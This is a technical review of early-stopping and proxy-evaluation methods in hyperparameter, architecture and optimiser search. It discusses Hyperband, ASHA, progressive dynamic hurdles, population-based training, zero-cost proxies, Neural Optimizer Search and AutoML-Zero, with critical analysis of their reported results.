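Anyone who uses successive halving has to decide how many candidates to start with. A fixed budget can pay for a short first look at many candidates or a longer first look at a few, and the better choice depends on how soon the curves separate, which is unknown at the start. Hyperband tries several answers in turn. It runs successive halving with different starting points, called brackets, and returns the best candidate from all of them. For a full run of 81 units, the brackets are:

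| Candidates at the start | Units before the first cut | Candidates trained for all 81 units | Cost without resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 | 405 |

Together the brackets use 1,701 units for 128 candidates. Each bracket draws its own candidates at random. The slow starter from the example would be ahead of the fast one at every cut only in the bottom two brackets, which hold 11 of the 128 candidates. Hyperband therefore limits the damage when the most aggressive schedule is a bad choice for the whole problem, but it does little to protect a single good candidate placed in a bracket that cuts too early for it.

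Li and colleagues tested the brackets separately on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The bracket with 27 candidates did best, and the full Hyperband method came close. On CIFAR-10 and a set of rotated digits, repeating the most aggressive bracket beat all the other methods by a wide margin. By their formula, that bracket's first cut came after roughly 120 of 30,000 training steps. The candidates were random settings of the step size and similar quantities. Such a sample can contain many settings that fail immediately, so this result is weak evidence about cuts among the close relatives that evolution produces.

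Successive halving also wastes time on a large cluster. Every candidate in a stage has to finish before any can move up, so one slow machine keeps the others idle (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removes this wait with an asynchronous version, ASHA, which promotes a candidate as soon as it is in the top third of those that have finished its stage so far. When no candidate qualifies, ASHA starts a new one. In the paper's example with nine candidates and nine machines, a fully trained candidate is ready in 13/9 of the time of a full run, or in the time of one full run if training can resume from saved weights. One machine running ordinary successive halving would need the time of three full runs.

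Early promotions are sometimes wrong, because better candidates may arrive later. Li and colleagues estimate about √n wrong promotions among n candidates in the first stage, or about 100 among 10,000. A wrong promotion uses some extra training but does not remove a good candidate. Under ASHA, a candidate that misses promotion can still be promoted later if enough others score worse. But the √n estimate assumes that candidates are drawn at random. If they improve from generation to generation, early ones compete for promotion against weaker candidates than later ones do.

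### Progressive dynamic hurdles

Successive halving and Hyperband draw their candidates without regard to earlier results, whereas in evolution the scores determine which candidates come next. In "The Evolved Transformer", So and colleagues designed their rule for evolutionary search. They found no adequate proxy task, so they scored candidates on the translation task itself and varied only the length of training.

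Progressive dynamic hurdles begins as an ordinary tournament search in which every candidate trains for the same small number of steps. After a set number of candidates, the search takes the mean fitness of the current population as the first hurdle. From then on, each new candidate whose fitness is above the hurdle after this initial training gets a second instalment of training and a new score. After another batch of candidates, the search sets a second hurdle at the mean fitness of the members that have trained longest. A candidate has to clear both hurdles to get a third instalment, and so on up to a chosen maximum.

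To test the method, So and colleagues used batches of 1,000 candidates and six instalments of 30,000 steps. They compared it with searches without hurdles that used about as much computation, including the 30,000-step and 300,000-step searches described earlier. The winners' perplexity after full retraining, over three runs of each search, was:

| Training per candidate | Candidates | Winner's perplexity (lower is better) |
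|---|---|---|
| Hurdles, 30,000 to 180,000 steps | 6,000 | 4.50 ± 0.01 |
| 15,000 steps | 29,714 | 4.57 ± 0.01 |
| 30,000 steps | 14,857 | 4.53 ± 0.07 |
| 180,000 steps | 2,477 | 4.58 ± 0.05 |
| 300,000 steps | 1,486 | 4.61 ± 0.02 |

All these searches started from the standard Transformer, which reached 4.75. When a search with hurdles started from random designs instead, it reached only 5.23, so the starting point mattered far more than the rule for dropping candidates.

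Among the searches without hurdles, those that trained each candidate for 30,000 steps did best. Searches with 15,000 steps tested twice as many candidates but found worse ones, and those with 180,000 or 300,000 steps had too few generations. The average advantage of hurdles over the 30,000-step searches, 0.03, is small compared with the spread of 0.07. One 30,000-step search found a better model than any search with hurdles, while others did much worse. So and colleagues therefore emphasise the consistency of searches with hurdles. They argue that a search with short training runs can drift towards designs that are strong only early in training, and that its scores would not reveal this. The results are consistent with that explanation, but three searches of each kind are too few to establish it. They also call the fixed pools of successive halving and Hyperband ineffective for a search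 space as large as theirs, but their comparison includes neither method.

So and colleagues used instalments of 60,000, 60,000 and 120,000 steps for the main search. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million steps, compared with 3.6 billion for training every candidate to the maximum. They then trained the 20 best for the full 300,000 steps and called the winner the Evolved Transformer. It also beat the Transformer on three other language tasks. Its lead in BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, was 0.7 points at 7 million weights, 0.5 at about 62 million and 0.2 at more than 210 million. They suggest overfitting as one reason the lead shrank, and found that the largest models gained from more layers instead of wider ones.

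### Fitness after unequal amounts of training

With hurdles, a tournament may compare one candidate's fitness after 30,000 steps with another's after 180,000. According to So and colleagues, this is fair because a tournament uses only the order of the scores, and the candidate with more training must have cleared a hurdle that the other failed. If fitness never falls during training, the same candidate wins as if both had stopped at the shorter length.

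Suppose the hurdle at 30,000 steps is 0.60. Candidate X scores 0.65 there, continues and ends with 0.70. Candidate Y scores 0.58 and stops. X wins any tournament against Y, and the comparison is "fair" in the sense that X was ahead at 30,000 steps. But that lead may not last. If Y would have reached 0.85 after 300,000 steps and X only 0.75, the search prefers the wrong candidate.

The argument also has a gap for candidates that the search scored before it had any hurdles. Suppose one of them, Z, scored 0.68 after 30,000 steps. Z was better than X at that length and would have passed the hurdle, but it was never trained further, so X's 0.70 now beats it in a tournament. The main effect is to favour newcomers over a good part of the population each time a hurdle comes in, since the hurdle is the population's mean and many members lie above it. Because So and colleagues removed the worst of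 a random draw, not the oldest, such members could remain for some time at a disadvantage.

Hurdles are better at catching candidates that were wrongly kept than those that were wrongly dropped. A candidate that starts fast and then levels off may pass at 30,000 steps, but it will fail a higher hurdle later. A slow starter is dropped at the first hurdle, so no later stage can correct the error.

### A dropped candidate has no descendants

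In successive halving with random candidates, a wrong cut loses one candidate, and the next batch is as likely as before to contain slow starters. In an evolutionary search, the next batch descends from the survivors. Suppose 10% of a population starts slowly because of an inherited feature, and these candidates leave half as many offspring as the others. After five generations, their share is about 0.3%. If the feature was useful in long runs, the search has lost it and everything further mutations might have built on it.

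In So and colleagues' search, candidates that failed a hurdle still entered the population with their low fitness. But each tournament drew 30 of the 100 members, and a candidate of middling rank had a chance of less than one in 100 billion of being the best in a draw, so slow starters were effectively excluded.

Two recent methods combine successive halving with evolution in different places. Both improve the code that surrounds a language model and lets it work on tasks, so a longer evaluation means more tasks, not more training. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) evaluates a group of offspring in stages, and each stage adds new tasks and removes the weakest offspring. The parent is evaluated on the same new tasks but is never removed, so the search keeps a good design even when all its offspring are worse.

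*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) applies successive halving after the search. This step brings back all valid candidates, including those with low fitness, and reuses their results from the search. It can rescue a candidate that scored poorly by chance in its first test, but it cannot recover the offspring that candidate would have had.

Early cuts are less risky when candidates are scored on a random sample of tasks. The average score over 20 tasks is then a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over all tasks, and standard statistics can bound its likely error. Jamieson and Talwalkar distinguish this case from learning curves, for which no such bound exists.

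### Population-based training

In population-based training, candidates inherit trained weights as well as a design. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train many networks at the same time, each with its own hyperparameters. At intervals, they compare the networks' performance and replace the weights and hyperparameters of weak networks with those of better ones. They then change the copied hyperparameters at random and continue training. The procedure takes no longer than a single training run, and it produces a hyperparameter schedule because the surviving line's hyperparameters change during training.

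The method bases each decision on performance at that moment, and Jaderberg and colleagues call it "inherently greedy". For example, lowering the learning rate (the step size) usually improves a network's accuracy at once, because smaller steps settle the weights. But a good schedule often keeps the rate high for much of the run, since that leads to better weights in the end. The method therefore overwrites a network that keeps its rate high, because that network performs worse at that point than one that has just lowered its rate.

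Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured this on ImageNet. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier and compared them every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes through the data. Those in the bottom quarter copied a random member of the top quarter and multiplied the learning rate by 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 or 2. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch with the schedule that the search had found:

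| Source of the schedule | Test accuracy, five runs |
|---|---|
| Population-based training | 71.69% ± 0.71 |
| FIRE PBT, the new variant | 76.51% ± 0.34 |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 76.60% ± 0.16 |

The ordinary method lowered the learning rate early and lost about five points. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) used the new variant to set learning rates and gives the same reason for avoiding the ordinary method. Optimisers trained on short runs show a related preference, known as short-horizon bias.

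FIRE PBT divides the networks into groups. The first, greedy group selects on current accuracy, as before. In the next group, a network's fitness depends on how well its weights do in later training. To measure this, a separate worker copies the weights and trains them with the greedy group's hyperparameters, for instance a low learning rate. If the copy's accuracy rises quickly, the original network gets a high fitness, even if its own accuracy at a high learning rate was poor. If the copy proves better than the best network in the greedy group, it replaces that network. With several groups in sequence, each contributes one section of the hyperparameter schedule.

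Dalibard and Jaderberg judge how quickly accuracy rises by aligning two curves at the point where accuracy is equal and comparing what happens next. They explicitly assume that, if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

The assumption covers only candidates "with similar hyperparameters". In the earlier example, the fast starter reaches a loss of 3.33 after 3 units, and its loss is then falling by 0.11 per unit. The slow starter reaches the same loss after about 9.4 units, and its loss is then falling by only 0.06 per unit, yet it ends lower. This does not contradict the assumption, because the two candidates are different designs. But a search for optimisers routinely compares different update rules, so it could not simply use rate of improvement as its fitness.

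*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) argues against indirect measures because "the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself". It divides the population into groups that all select on actual performance, but at different intervals. Groups that select often make quick progress, while groups that select rarely give slow starters more time before they can be dropped. This avoids assuming a shape for the performance curves, but makes selection slower in part of the population.

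### Early discarding in policy search

Evolutionary search can also design policies, the rules by which a robot or a game character chooses its actions. Here an evaluation is an attempt at a task, such as 30 seconds of exploring a room, and stopping early means ending the attempt before it is complete. Successive halving isn't very useful with a real robot, because one can't pause a policy mid-movement, try another and then resume the first.

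In *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023) compare each new policy with the best one so far, using both policies' scores at the current step and one grace period (a fixed number of steps) earlier. They stop evaluating the new policy if the higher of its two scores is below the lower of the best policy's two. In effect, a new policy may lag behind the best one by one grace period.

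When scores fall over time, the rule can give a failing policy a better final score than a good one. In one of their test tasks, a policy has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, and loses up to 16.27 points at each step. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps, the grace period is 10 steps and the best policy loses 5 points per step, ending with −1,000. A policy that does nothing loses 16.27 points per step, so it has −81 at step 5 and −244 at step 15. The best policy had −25 and −75 at those steps. Since −81 is below −75, the rule stops the inactive policy at −244, a much better score than −1,000. The argument So and colleagues give for comparing unequal runs fails here, because it holds only if fitness never falls.

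Arza and colleagues give two remedies: never recording a partly evaluated policy as the best, or adding a constant to each step's score so that the total always rises. They used only the first because they wanted to test the rule without altering the tasks, so false fitness values could still mislead the evolution. Even so, the search for a pendulum policy reached a median score of −10 in under 150 seconds, compared with more than 300 without early discarding.

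Elsewhere the benefit depended on whether a task already had its own stopping rule. Six of the tasks used simulated bodies such as a walking ant. The general rule helped significantly in two of them and made no difference in three, where the simulator already ended an attempt when the body fell over or the pendulum dropped. When Arza and colleagues switched off these built-in rules and retested three tasks, the general rule saved a lot of time in all three. In the video game *Super Mario*, the general rule did about as well as a rule written for that game, which ends an attempt when the character has not moved forward for 50 steps.

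Arza and colleagues also describe an earlier rule by Bongard that saves time without changing the result. The score is a sum over several subtasks, each of which can only lower it. If the best candidate of a generation scores −10 in total and another is at −11 after two of its four subtasks, the second can't catch up, so stopping it is safe. The rule also requires that only the best candidate has offspring. With tournament selection, the exact scores of the losers can still matter.

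Another approach is to learn the threshold from the search's own data. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) does this for a method that evolves neural networks through an indirect description. These networks tend to start learning either early or not at all, so an early score is informative. The rule, derived from a random initial population, saved 41.6% of the computation on validation runs. It used 64% less computation than Hyperband and gave a higher mean fitness, but Hyperband found a slightly better best candidate, which is usually the goal of a search. In a simulation on older data, the rule also dropped some slow starters by mistake. Because the threshold comes from random candidates, it would need rechecking once evolution has changed the population.

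### Easy tasks as gates

A search can also test each candidate on an easy task first and evaluate it further only if it passes. Co-Reyes and others (2021) did this in an evolutionary search for reinforcement-learning algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write candidates, likewise tests them in stages of increasing difficulty.

Suppose the easy task takes 1 unit of compute, the hard tasks take 100, and nine out of ten candidates fail the easy task and are dropped. The average is then 11 units per candidate instead of 101. Balancing a pole on a cart is a convenient easy task because an attempt ends when the pole falls, so the worst policies take the least time to test.

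An easy task used as a gate only has to let through the candidates that would succeed on the hard tasks, whereas a proxy also has to rank good candidates correctly. A low bar makes the gate more likely to meet this requirement, but it can still drop an algorithm whose strengths show only on hard tasks, such as one that explores cautiously and learns a simple task too slowly to pass in time. Raising the bar saves more computation but makes such losses more likely. If the search also uses the score on the easy task as fitness, that task becomes an ordinary proxy and has to rank candidates correctly.

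## What tables of completed training runs show about early and cheap scores

Researchers can check whether an early-stopping rule discards good candidates by training many candidates to the end once and recording each one's score after every epoch in a table. They then apply the rule to the recorded scores, giving it only those available at each point, and look up the final scores of the candidates it dropped. Lookups take almost no computation, so researchers can use one table to compare many rules on the same candidates.

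A rule's *regret* is the difference between the score of the candidate it chooses and the best possible score, as defined in *Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (2022). If a rule picks a network with 91% accuracy and the table contains one with 93%, the regret is two points. That paper uses two of the standard tables. LCBench holds 2,000 networks for each of 35 tabular datasets, each trained for 50 epochs. NAS-Bench-201 holds 15,625 architectures for classifying small images, each trained for 200 epochs.

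Some benchmarks fill the gaps between completed runs with a model that predicts the missing scores. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, avoided two such benchmarks because predicted learning curves are smoother than real ones. Smoother curves probably make early scores look more reliable than they are.

### Curves that worsen or cross

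The Learning Curves Database, or LCDB, records how error changes with the number of training examples for common learning algorithms, including decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks. In 2022, after the first version, Mohr and others concluded that most curves are well-behaved, meaning that more data always helps and each addition helps less than the one before.

The revised database, *LCDB 1.1*, contains a higher proportion of ill-behaved curves than the first version. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) start with 16 training examples, increase the number by about 9% at a time and repeat each measurement 25 times. For each curve, they test whether chance could explain the largest rise in error between a smaller and a larger training set. On 72 carefully selected datasets, 11.1% of curves got significantly worse at some point, and 14.3% either did so or broke the rule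 of diminishing returns. The same tests find that 8.1% of curves in the first version, which used coarser steps, had either problem. The tests can wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, but they also miss small violations.

A few algorithms produce most of the ill-behaved curves. On the full set of 265 datasets, 58% of curves were ill-behaved for one type of support vector machine and 28% for the small neural network, compared with less than 2% for decision trees. Some of the neural network's bad scores arose when the number of examples was not a multiple of the batch size, because the last batch could then contain a single example, which disrupted training. The resulting peaks disappeared once Yan and colleagues put all input features on a standard scale.

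A curve that worsens harms a search only if it crosses another algorithm's curve, and well-behaved curves can cross too. Yan and colleagues therefore tested crossings separately. They ran successive halving on one group of five algorithms whose curves rarely cross and on another five whose curves often do. In the first group, it nearly always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up. In the second, it missed both in about 80% of cases when the first cut came at 16 examples. That is worse than picking one of the five at random, which would miss both 60% of the time.

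Starting at 59 examples instead of 16 narrowed the gap between the groups. This fits Jamieson and Talwalkar's guarantee, which applies only once the curves have settled. The 80% figure is close to a worst case, because Yan and colleagues chose the second group for its crossing curves and 16 examples is an extremely small training set. Forecasting doesn't easily solve the problem either, because when Yan and colleagues fitted a standard formula, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger for curves that worsen than for those that don't.

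### Discarding after one epoch

Other tables suggest that a very short training run is often enough to identify good settings. In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) drew 200 random settings for a small neural network and trained each for one epoch. They then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs and kept the best of those. This takes 500 epochs, while training all 200 in full takes 20,000. On Naval Propulsion, a regression task, the two methods ended with similar errors. Successive halving used about four times as many epochs as the one-epoch rule and did no better.

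In the noise model, scores are least reliable among the top candidates. On Naval Propulsion, however, the order of the good networks settled after about five epochs, while the order of the bad ones kept changing until the end. One epoch was too short to pick the single best network, so the rule keeps three.

The larger study, by Egele and colleagues, covers four regression tasks and 13 classification tasks. For each classification task they trained 1,000 random networks, which took about an hour on 400 graphics processors and left around 850 usable curves. They then replayed searches over 200 candidates, ten times for each stopping rule. The simplest rule trains every candidate for a fixed number of epochs, from 1 to 100. They compared it with a version of successive halving that handles one candidate at a time, and with two rules that forecast the final score.

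Each rule can be made more or less strict, so each offers a range of trade-offs between error and training time. Stopping after a fixed number of epochs covered the widest range on 16 of the 17 tasks. On the remaining task, which concerned Parkinson's disease, successive halving covered 93% of the trade-offs that all the rules offered together, and the fixed number of epochs covered 88%.

Stopping after a single epoch gave a significantly worse final error than other rules on at least four of the 13 classification tasks. Egele and colleagues plot the error of the chosen network and don't reduce the loss to one regret figure. Their measure is 1 − R², which is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a model no better than a constant guess. On the regression tasks, they describe the one-epoch result as at least of the same order of magnitude as the others, but differences within that range could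 still matter to someone looking for the best design.

The forecasting rules did not solve this problem. One used nearly the same number of epochs whether the certainty required to drop a candidate was set at 50% or 95%, which suggests that its forecasts were far too confident. The other dropped so few candidates that it saved little training.

Egele and colleagues explain the success of discarding candidates after one epoch by pointing out that some of the best final networks were also among the best at the start. That is enough for their purpose, because losing a slow starter does no harm if a fast starter ends up equally good. In an evolutionary search, losing the slow starter would also mean losing its descendants, which a replay with random candidates doesn't measure.

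The random sampling also made the task easier. The settings included step sizes from 0.00001 to 10, starting weights of zero and up to 20 layers. In three of the classification tasks, about 80% of the networks did worse than always guessing the most common class. One epoch may be enough to filter out these networks, but, as with Hyperband's random settings, that is little evidence of how well it can choose among working designs.

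Such failures can account for much of a rank correlation. Suppose half the candidates fail and a score ranks every working candidate above every failed one, but orders the candidates within each group randomly, so it gives no information about which working candidate is best. For a large table, Spearman's coefficient is still 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If 80% fail, it is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48.

An epoch also means different amounts of training for different candidates. In the regression tables the batch size ranges from 8 to 64, so one epoch on Naval Propulsion gives a network about 900 weight updates with the smallest batches and about 110 with the largest. Ranking after one epoch may therefore favour small batches simply because they allow more updates. A search for optimisers can avoid this by fixing the batch size and the number of steps.

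### Shorter time limits for whole search programs

Short runs can also be compared with longer ones for AutoML frameworks, which automatically choose and tune a model for a new dataset. The AutoML Benchmark compares these frameworks on 104 tabular tasks with limits of one and four hours, which takes about 40,000 processor hours per framework. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) tested 11 frameworks with limits of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The frameworks' average ranks at any two of these limits had a correlation above 0.96.

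Averaging over 104 tasks hides considerable changes in rank on individual tasks. On datasets with more than 1,000 features, the correlation between the 5-minute and 60-minute ranks on a single task was sometimes below 0.5. GAMA, which uses evolution, fell from an average rank of 7.85 at 60 minutes to 9.31 at 5 minutes. Campero Jurado and colleagues note that an evolutionary framework without time to score its first population does little more than random search. But TPOT, which also uses evolution, improved from 9.05 to 8.44, since a framework's rank also depends on the failures of the others.

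They also let five frameworks end the whole search early, for example after three generations without improvement. Regret here is the difference between results with and without early stopping, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean early stopping made the result worse. TPOT's regret ranged from −1 to 1, while AutoGluon, the strongest framework overall, often saved time with a regret near zero. Early stopping sometimes improved the result.

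In tests for each type of task, the average regret did not differ significantly from zero. This is weak evidence of safety, because the averages include −244,612 and 7,317, which are far outside the scale, and tests on such figures could easily have missed a real loss. Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest that outliers or mismatched units may explain these averages.

### What scores from untrained networks reward

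Tables are especially useful for testing zero-cost proxies. These scores require no training, so once a table supplies the final accuracies, anyone can quickly compare a new score with them. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) computed 13 such scores on 28 tasks, in about 1.5 million evaluations that averaged 2.6 seconds each.

Two of the 13 scores are plain counts of the network's weights (params) and of the arithmetic operations it performs (flops). Across all the tasks, flops and a score named nwot had the highest rank correlations with final accuracy. Almost every score did well on the widely used NAS-Bench-201, including snip and grasp, which on average did worse than the plain counts elsewhere. On some tasks, such as predicting the layout of a room from a picture, all 13 did poorly. A researcher who tested a new score only on NAS-Bench-201 would therefore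 have greatly overestimated how well it works in general.

Krishnakumar and colleagues then measured how strongly each score depends on visible features of a network. The table gives Pearson's correlation with the number of weights, which compares the values themselves and not their ranks, in two search spaces:

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
| flops | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| nwot | 0.74 | 0.95 |
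| zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| snip | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| jacov | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy after training | 0.09 | 0.47 |

In NAS-Bench-101, network size is almost uncorrelated with accuracy, but several scores tend to be much higher for large networks. If the relations are roughly linear, networks two standard deviations above average on nwot have 1.5 standard deviations more weights than average, compared with 0.2 for networks two standard deviations above average in accuracy. Price's equation therefore predicts that when a search selects on nwot, the networks in its population should grow, with little gain in accuracy from the extra size. Krishnakumar and colleagues measured the correlations in fixed collections of networks, so they did not observe this growth.

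The formula for nwot, described in *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026), helps to explain the preference. The program passes a batch of images through the untrained network, records which units each image switches on, and fills a grid in which each entry counts the units where two images agree. The score is the logarithm of the grid's determinant, which grows as the images produce more distinct patterns. If a network has twice as many units but any two images still agree on the same share of them, every entry in the grid doubles. For a batch of 64 images, the score then rises by 64 × ln 2, or about 44, although the network distinguishes the images no better.

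Besides size, another such feature is the number of skip connections, which let a signal bypass part of the network. In NAS-Bench-301, accuracy rises slightly with this number (a correlation of 0.13), but nine of the 13 scores fall as it rises. Selecting on one of those nine would tend to remove skip connections, even though they go with slightly higher accuracy.

### Removing a bias

Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct the scores by dividing each by b + C, where b measures the unwanted feature and C is an adjustable constant. They chose C in three ways: to remove the correlation with the feature, to match the correlation that accuracy has with it, or to get the best correlation with accuracy. The numbers below are Pearson correlations with accuracy:

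| Score and feature | Original | Bias removed | Bias matched | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synflow, module size (CIFAR-100) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| synflow, module size (small ImageNet) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| l2-norm, surplus of convolutions over pooling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| nwot, surplus of convolutions over pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| flops, skip connections | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.43 |

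The largest gain is 0.03, and three of the five scores don't improve. Finding the best C also requires the accuracies that the score is supposed to predict. Krishnakumar and colleagues conclude that one can improve the scores by reducing the biases, which is true for two of the scores but makes the results sound more promising than they are.

Removing the bias completely makes every score worse. The features are somewhat related to accuracy in these search spaces, so the correction removes useful information along with the bias. For nwot, hardly any correlation is left. Either most of its correlation with accuracy came from the mix of operations, or dividing by b + C is too crude a correction.

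Combining the scores worked much better. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a model on 100 fully trained examples to predict accuracy from an architecture's description. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the true accuracies. Adding all 13 scores as inputs raised the correlation to 0.91, and the scores alone did equally well. The model can learn from the 100 examples how much weight to give each score, which a search using a single score cannot do.

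### Searches that evolve the score

Some researchers now use evolutionary search to design the proxy itself. EZNAS evolved formulas with genetic programming. In the later *Bi-EZP*, Lai and colleagues have a language model write short programs that combine four training-free scores, including nwot. For each program, a numerical method tunes the coefficients on 80% of a sample of architectures with known accuracies. The program's fitness is the Kendall correlation between its scores and accuracy on the other 20%. The language model then varies programs chosen by tournament selection.

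Tuning each formula's coefficients before scoring it keeps the search from rejecting a good formula for poor initial coefficients. Holding back 20% of the sample gives some protection against formulas that merely fit the other 80%. But the search compares many formulas on the same held-back architectures, so the winner's fitness is again probably an overestimate. Lai and colleagues therefore evaluate the winner on architectures outside the sample. They report competitive results on several sets of architectures, including results from a search in a separate design space.

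The method still needs full training, but at an earlier stage. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that discovering the formula relies on the accuracies of trained networks. The formula saves computation only if it still works on architectures whose accuracies are not already known. They cite evidence that a proxy can be informative in one search space and misleading in another. They also put no limit or penalty on a program's complexity, which makes it easier for a program to fit one table closely. Their fitness measure, like any ordinary rank correlation, gives no extra weight to ordering the best architectures correctly.

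### What a replay leaves untested

Most of these tables cover small image or tabular tasks, and they usually vary only the length of training or the amount of data. A search for optimisers may also change the model size between proxy and target. When Egele and colleagues stopped after one epoch, the proxy was 1% of the full run on the same network. That gap is far smaller than the one between Chen and colleagues' short tests and their target jobs. Some newer benchmarks include bigger tasks. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* uses one benchmark for an ImageNet classifier and two for Transformers, with up to 99 epochs of training, but the candidates are still hyperparameter settings, not new update rules.

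Researchers also keep testing new rules on the same few tables. *Hyperparameter Optimization via Budget Allocation in Lipschitz Spaces* (2025) uses LCBench and describes it as a standard testbed in recent work. Yet Egelé and colleagues had found in 2023 that the one-epoch rule comes close to the other methods on LCBench, and had called for harder benchmarks on which it would fail. Good results on LCBench may therefore be weak evidence for a new rule.

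Most tables contain randomly chosen candidates, which is their most important gap for evolutionary search. NAS-Bench-201 is a partial exception because it contains every design in its small search space, so researchers can replay a complete evolutionary search. Krishnakumar and colleagues did this with a method that combines evolution and an accuracy predictor, and found that adding the 13 training-free scores to the predictor helped most early in the search. This may be because the scores are better at rejecting poor designs than at ordering good ones, but the scores also add less later on, when the predictor has more trained examples to learn from.

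Larger search spaces are too big for a complete table. Krishnakumar and colleagues scored 11,221 of the about 10¹⁸ possible architectures in NAS-Bench-301. The number of possible optimiser programs has no fixed limit, and a random sample is unlikely to include the unusual ones that evolution produces after thousands of rounds of selection.

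## Searches for optimisers written as programs

Since no table of results covers all optimiser programs, most evidence about proxy tasks comes from reports on the searches. The researchers tested a few winners on larger tasks, which shows whether those winners still performed well but not whether the search discarded a better program.

### Neural Optimizer Search

*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. A small network, the controller, generated update rules as short formulas and was rewarded according to the accuracy of an image classifier trained with each rule. Each part of a formula takes two quantities, such as the current slope and its running average, applies a function to each and combines the results. The search space typically contained between a million and 100 billion possible rules.

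The classifier was a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each rule, the program tried seven step sizes, from 0.00001 to 10, training for one epoch with each on 10,000 images. It then trained the network for five epochs with the best step size and measured accuracy on 5,000 other images. Testing a rule usually took less than 10 minutes, and a search on 100 ordinary processors generally converged within a day.

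Bello and colleagues write that this proxy gives enough signal about much larger models, but they report no rank correlation to support it. As a check, they trained dozens of the top rules for 300 epochs on Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 9 million weights, and stopped unpromising runs early by simple heuristics that they don't specify. Two families of rules stood out:

```
PowerSign:  w = w − η · e^(sign(g)·sign(m)) · g
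AddSign:    w = w − η · (1 + sign(g)·sign(m)) · g
```

As in Lion's rule, g is the current slope, m is its running average and η is the step size. If g and m have the same sign, PowerSign multiplies the ordinary step by 2.72 and AddSign doubles it. If they have opposite signs, PowerSign divides the step by 2.72 and AddSign leaves the weight unchanged.

On Wide ResNet with a constant learning rate, the best variant of AddSign reached 94.3%, against 92.3% for plain gradient descent. This variant has its own schedule, which repeatedly fades the sign term out and back in. The advantage disappeared when every optimiser could use an ordinary schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Plain gradient descent then reached 95.3%, and the variants of the new rules reached between 95.1% and 95.4%.

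Bello and colleagues also list 28 other promising rules as examples that did well on Wide ResNet. With a constant learning rate, all 28 had a higher final test accuracy than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, but only 14 beat momentum, a much older method that steps along a running average of the slopes.

Results on other tasks were mixed. PowerSign reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a small network, against 73.5% for the existing optimiser, and beat the existing optimiser by 0.5 BLEU points on English–German translation. On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling dataset, PowerSign and AddSign did worse than Adam, with perplexities of 64.8 and 65.2 against 63.3. Bello and colleagues had chosen the ranges for the other settings using Adam, which may have put their rules at a disadvantage.

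Chen and colleagues later compared both rules with AdamW and Lion on ImageNet. They tuned the step size and weight decay for each optimiser, and trained two sizes of vision transformer, a Transformer that reads an image as a series of patches:

| Optimiser | ViT-S/16, 22 million weights | ViT-B/16, 87 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| PowerSign | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 77.37% | 78.50% |
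| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |

PowerSign and AddSign also did worse than the four other hand-designed optimisers in the comparison. Chen and colleagues say this fits earlier observations that automatically discovered optimisers generalise poorly to real tasks. However, the proxy and the larger check in 2017 both used convolutional networks. The comparison therefore tests the rules on a new kind of network as well as a harder task, and it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

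### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real and colleagues evolved complete learning algorithms. Each candidate program had one part that set up the variables, one that made predictions and one that learned from each example. Evolution started from empty programs and could insert any of 65 basic mathematical operations, so the search had to find the network and the optimiser together.

An early experiment shows how a candidate can fit its proxy too closely. Real and colleagues generated data with a small "teacher" network that had random weights, and searched for programs that could reproduce its outputs. When the search used a single task, the evolved program had the teacher's weights hard-coded, so it scored well but did no learning. When the search used many tasks, for example 100, each task had a different teacher, so no fixed set of weights could work. The search then produced a program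 that learned the weights by gradient descent.

For the main search, Real and colleagues built tasks from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and held out the other nine for choosing among the winners. Each task had 8,000 training examples, and each evaluation covered one to ten tasks.

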